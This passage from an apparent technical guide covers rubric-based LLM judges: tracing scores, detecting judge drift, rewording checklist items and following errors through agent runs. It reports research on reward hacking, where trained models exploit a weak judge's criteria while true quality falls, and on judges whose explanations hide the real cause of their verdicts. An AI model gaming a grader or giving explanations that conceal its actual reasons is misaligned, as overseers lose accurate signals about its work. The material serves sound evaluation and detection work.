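Other remedies change the checklist. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds items during training by comparing pairs of answers, which can expose faults that nobody predicted. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weak items before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the items at each step, so that a trick aimed at one item doesn't always work.

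Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger check, Qwen3-8B's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training and 16.4 points with half the items left out. The two peaks differed by only about two points, so stopping training at the peak would achieve most of dropout's benefit. But the weak judge's score kept rising, so it couldn't be used to tell when to stop.

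Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers while it can see the checklist, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the checklist. The difference shrinks as the model learns the checklist's criteria during training. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to test such warnings by giving a judge known biases and tracking when the model starts to exploit them.

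A shop that never trains a model can have a milder form of the same problem. If its developers keep rewriting the chatbot's instructions until the checklist score rises, they also select for whatever the judge scores highly, even if it doesn't make the replies better. They should regularly have someone compare old and new replies without the checklist. Kettle replies are short, so each comparison should take less than the two minutes the lawyers needed.

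## Tracing a bad score to its cause

People who compare old and new replies without the checklist can tell whether the chatbot got worse, but not why its score fell. To find out why, the shop needs a trace, which is the stored record of every verdict and combining step behind a score.

### What a trace contains

Suppose the shop updates its chatbot. The new version apologises for the broken kettle, promises a full refund in two weeks and tells the customer to throw the kettle away. For the item on refund time, the program stores:

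| Part of the trace | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Versions | The exact versions of the chatbot, the judge, its prompt and the checklist |
| Item | Does the reply say that the refund takes ten working days? |
| Verdict | No, with a probability of 0.06 for "yes" |
| Evidence | "a full refund in two weeks" |
| Combining step | Four of five items passed, equal weights, score 80% |

A graph's trace also needs to show which nodes the evaluation passed through. Chen and colleagues' graph-structured rubrics record every operator's inputs, output and settings, so a program can repeat the steps that combine the judgements without calling the judge again.

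### A falling score

The shop grades 200 replies from each version, and the average score drops from 95.0% to 87.8%. The stored verdicts give the pass rate for each item.

| Item | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the damage | 98% | 97% |
| Promises a full refund | 97% | 98% |
| Says ten working days | 93% | 58% |
| Explains what to do with the kettle | 88% | 87% |
| Is polite | 99% | 99% |

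The item on refund time fell by 35 points and counts for a fifth of the score, so it accounts for 7.0 of the 7.2 points lost. The judge failed 84 of the new version's replies on this item. The manager reads 20 of them and finds that 17 promise the refund in two weeks, which is the same as ten working days, while three give a wrong time. If the other failures are similar, about 94% of the new replies give the right time, and the update did no harm. The judge followed the question's wording, which should have allowed "two weeks".

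The trace led the manager to the right item, but it couldn't show whether the replies should have failed. The pass rates would have been the same if the new chatbot had started promising refunds in three days.

### Checks that separate the causes

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule combined the verdicts wrongly | Recalculate the score from the stored verdicts | The score differs, or the verdicts are right and the score still makes no sense |
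| The judge changed | Have today's judge regrade old replies | It gives different verdicts on the same text, beyond its usual variation |
| The judge misread the new replies | Have a person answer the same item | The person and the judge disagree |
| The item is badly worded | Ask whether the failed replies are acceptable | The verdict fits the wording, but the reply is fine |
| The chatbot got worse | Read the failed replies against the policy | The verdict is right and the reply is wrong |

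Recalculating the score takes almost no compute, so it makes sense to do it first. The program can also reverse one verdict to show how much it affected the score. In a decision graph, following the other branch may require new judge calls.

The person who reads the replies should answer each item before seeing the judge's verdict. They should also read some replies that passed, because a search for low scores can catch a wrong "no", which lowers the score, but tends to miss a wrong "yes". Such a search would never have found the original kettle reply, which promised three days.

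Strong models can also fail because a test is badly written. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the policy, which gave the user a better solution than the one required to pass.

### Has the judge changed?

Companies that offer models over the internet can update them without notice, so a chatbot's score may fall because the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a program that checks for this continuously by having the judge regrade a fixed set of human-labelled replies while it grades new ones. One statistical test tracks the scores on new replies, and a second tracks the gap between the judge's grades and the human labels on the fixed set. If the second test raises an alarm before the first does, or within a set number of items afterwards, the program attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes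 the change to the chatbot.

Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through each of 60 runs, and the method identified the changed judge in all of them. A stricter grading prompt was harder to diagnose because it also made the system look worse. With a window of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test on the latest scores after each new score. This raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each repetition adds another chance of error.

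Testing the judge on the fixed set can't rule out mistakes on new kinds of reply. In the shop's case, the old replies say "ten working days", so the judge would grade them as before. The method would then attribute the bad score to the chatbot, whose replies had changed but were no worse.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes a judge whose scoring got much worse after an update. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were not in version 3.1's top 30%. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and in a separate test on 24 proposals, the number of defects it listed helped to tell sound proposals from flawed ones. The model failed at turning its assessment into a score, so anyone reading only the comments would have missed the problem.

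The recommendation is to make about 200 test calls before switching judges. If the new judge gives nearly every response the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it. If the two judges' rankings of the responses differ more than one judge's rankings do when it repeats its grading, the evaluator has to regrade everything. If the scores only shift up or down together, adjusting them is enough. Qwen 3.6 mostly showed this kind of shift, giving scores about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5's.

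### Locked rubrics and checked quotations

A trace is easier to use if the criteria can't change between runs and the evidence is real. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system called RULERS for this purpose:

1. A model turns a written rubric into a list of qualities, 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score levels and rules for evidence. The program stores them with a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone edits it.
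2. The judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and quotes supporting passages. The program checks that each quotation appears in the sentence or paragraph the judge cited.
3. The program combines the marks into a score for each quality. A formula fitted to 200 texts with human scores then converts these into a final score.

In one published trace, a student argues for joining a programme that shipped aid overseas after the Second World War. The judge gave a 2 for stating a clear position and a 1 for explaining how the evidence supports it. All eight pieces of evidence passed the check. The four qualities scored 4, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3.5. The formula raised this to 4, matching the human score. Someone who disputes the 4 can see that the formula added the last half point.

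The next table compares RULERS with a single overall score. The figures are quadratic weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements with the human score more than small ones.

| Texts | GPT-4o-mini: overall | GPT-4o-mini: RULERS | Llama 3.1 8B: overall | Llama 3.1 8B: RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays based on sources | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
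| English learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The small Llama model gains a lot on essays, but the comparison favours RULERS because it learned from 200 human scores. When Hong and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to GPT-4o-mini's overall scores, the results rose to 0.54, 0.37, 0.34 and 0.56. RULERS still leads clearly on both sets of essays, but the published trace shows that the RULERS formula also uses essay length, which the adjustment to the overall scores did not. Longer essays often get higher marks, so length may explain part of the lead.

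Removing the quotations and their check lowered GPT-4o-mini's agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, which is within the margin of error. The quotations mainly help whoever reads the trace. The check confirms that a quoted passage exists, but not that it supports the verdict. The judge in the first kettle example could have quoted "three working days" accurately and still marked the refund time as correct, but the manager, reading the quotation, would have spotted the mistake at once. Quotations help less when the verdict is that something is missing, because there is nothing to quote.

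### Following an error through an agent's run

When an AI agent does a task in several steps, one early mistake can make every later step look bad. Guo and colleagues' AgentEval, which gives the judge the outputs of earlier steps, also tries to find the original mistake. Its graph links the agent's steps, not the evaluator's questions.

The judge scores each step from 1 to 5, and a step fails if it scores below a threshold, usually 3. The program then looks at the steps that fed into the failed one. If any of them also failed, it attributes the failure to the one with the lowest score. If none did, it marks the step as a root cause. Suppose an agent looks up order 4171 instead of 4117, finds a toaster and writes to the customer about it. All three steps may fail, but the program follows the links back to the wrong order number.

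Of 847 failed steps in 450 runs, 535 followed from an earlier failure. On the 150 runs that people had annotated, the program found the right root cause 72% of the time, compared with 38% when the judge graded every step separately. Two human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. When the program was wrong, it was usually one step away from the true cause. It was most often wrong because several independent failures had led into the same step.

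Guo and colleagues report that weaker judges lose slightly more accuracy in finding causes than in detecting failures. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell seven points on causes and six on detection. The kind of task mattered more. On two outside benchmarks, covering customer service and programming, the program found the right cause only 52% to 61% of the time.

They also tested 30 diagnoses by replacing the step the program had identified as the cause with a correct one and regrading the later steps. This confirmed 26. The same judge graded both versions, though, so part of the improvement may come from the judge scoring later steps higher when an earlier step is better.

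The rule treats every failure that follows another as a consequence of it, so a second, independent mistake stays hidden until someone fixes the first.

### Rewriting items that people and models read differently

If people and judges keep disagreeing on the same item, the item may be badly worded. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) revises a checklist of 21 yes/no questions based on such disagreements. Researchers use the checklist to assess how fully an article reports a type of statistical analysis that groups people by how they change over time. Five models answered the questions for 38 articles on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that experts had already assessed.

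The judge models agreed with the experts only about 10% of the time on the worst item, which was whether the article included plots for every statistical model its authors had tried. The judges often answered yes after finding one plot, while the experts required all of them.

The researchers replaced vague terms with things a reader can observe, split double questions, removed "if" conditions and asked only for what an article could be expected to state. Eight experts commented on the changes.

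| Problem | Old item | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Partial reporting | Are group sizes reported for each model? | One item for the final model, another for all models tested |
| Two questions in one | Is the number of models reported, including a one-group model? | Two separate items |
| Vague wording | Is there information about the distribution of the variables? | The same question, with examples such as tests for normality |
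| Condition | If the goal is to classify cases, is entropy reported? | Is entropy reported? |

They also dropped four items, including the one about plots, leaving 19. The next table compares the judges with the experts on the PTSD articles. The kappas are for single items, and the ranking columns give Spearman correlations for the articles' total scores.

| Judge | Kappa: old | Kappa: new | Ranking: old | Ranking: new |
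|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Magistral Small | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Agreement on items rose for every judge, but some of the gain is automatic because the researchers removed items that had caused trouble. For these articles, the researchers also matched the experts' old answers to the new items instead of having the experts answer the new questions. On articles about two other subjects, the new checklist gave kappas of 0.41 to 0.72, but the old checklist wasn't tested on those articles. Clearer wording probably helped, though the study can't show by how much. It is also unclear from the study why GPT-5 mini ranked the articles less accurately while its verdicts improved.

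Dropping an item because models can't answer it also means the checklist no longer covers what that item tested. If the judge keeps misreading the item on refund time, the shop should reword it or have a person check it, because wrong refund times matter to customers.

### Explanations that leave out the reason

A trace often includes the judge's explanation of its verdict, but that explanation may not give the real cause. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding irrelevant labels to pairs of texts, for example dating one text to 1950 and the other to 2025. They then swapped the labels and recorded whether the judge's choice changed and whether its explanation mentioned the date.

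On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text 71 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points on factual answers, and its explanations never mentioned the date either. Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations on factual answers, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. Each test used only 100 pairs. The judges also made overall comparisons, so the effect may be smaller for a checklist item about one fact.

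Making the judge collect evidence first may help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compare summaries, one of which was padded with redundant text. When the judges gave a verdict and then explained it, 30% to 55% of the explanations echoed the padding, for example by praising the detail. When the judges first had to write notes with quotations and then score from those notes alone, the share fell to 15% to 26%.

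The share rose to between 48% and 70% when the judges were told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, without fixing the evidence first. Naming several criteria in one prompt made the explanations worse. Tapwal and colleagues report no margins of error and tested only summaries.

Editing a reply and grading it again, as in the first kettle example, is a more reliable way to find the reason for a verdict. The manager can replace "two weeks" with "ten working days" in a failed reply and leave everything else alone. If the verdict changes to yes, and the same edit changes it in most of the other failed replies, the wording caused the failures, even if the judge gave a different reason.

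### Do traces make debugging faster?

Guo and colleagues, who developed AgentEval, report that the median time to find a root cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes in a four-month trial with 18 engineers. But the 4.2 hours come from a survey in which engineers estimated how long 47 earlier incidents had taken, including time spent communicating. The 22 minutes come from system logs, which cover the time from the alert to the first code change and may leave out some of the early investigation. The trial had no comparison group, and Guo and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the difference.

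The trial produced some useful diagnoses. In the customer-service agent, 23% of failures came from a bug that cut off the text of the company's policy, and fixing it lowered the failure rate by eight points. Of the 23 alerts that performance had worsened, the teams judged eight to be real, 12 borderline and three false.

*Evalet* (2025) reports a controlled study of how many problems people found in a fixed time, not how quickly they found a cause. Ten people reviewed a judge's assessments of stories and advertisements, once as separate verdicts on short passages and once as an overall explanation for each text. In 15 minutes, they found an average of 3.4 faults in the judge's work with the separate verdicts and 2.3 with the overall explanations. With the separate verdicts, they found fewer faults in the texts themselves, 2.7 against 3.6, though this difference could be due to chance. Some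 said they lost sight of the text as a whole when using the separate verdicts.

Finding a fault didn't always help participants fix it. When they tried to correct two known problems in the judge's instructions, those with separate verdicts succeeded in 77% of test cases for advertisements, compared with 73% for the others. For horror stories, they succeeded in only 25%, compared with 38% for the others. Each figure comes from five people.

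No published study appears to have tested, with a comparison group, whether a trace helps people find the cause of a wrong checklist or graph score faster. A company could test this by planting known faults, such as a wrong weight, a misleading item or a worse chatbot, and timing how long two groups of engineers take to find them. Only one group would be able to see the stored verdicts.
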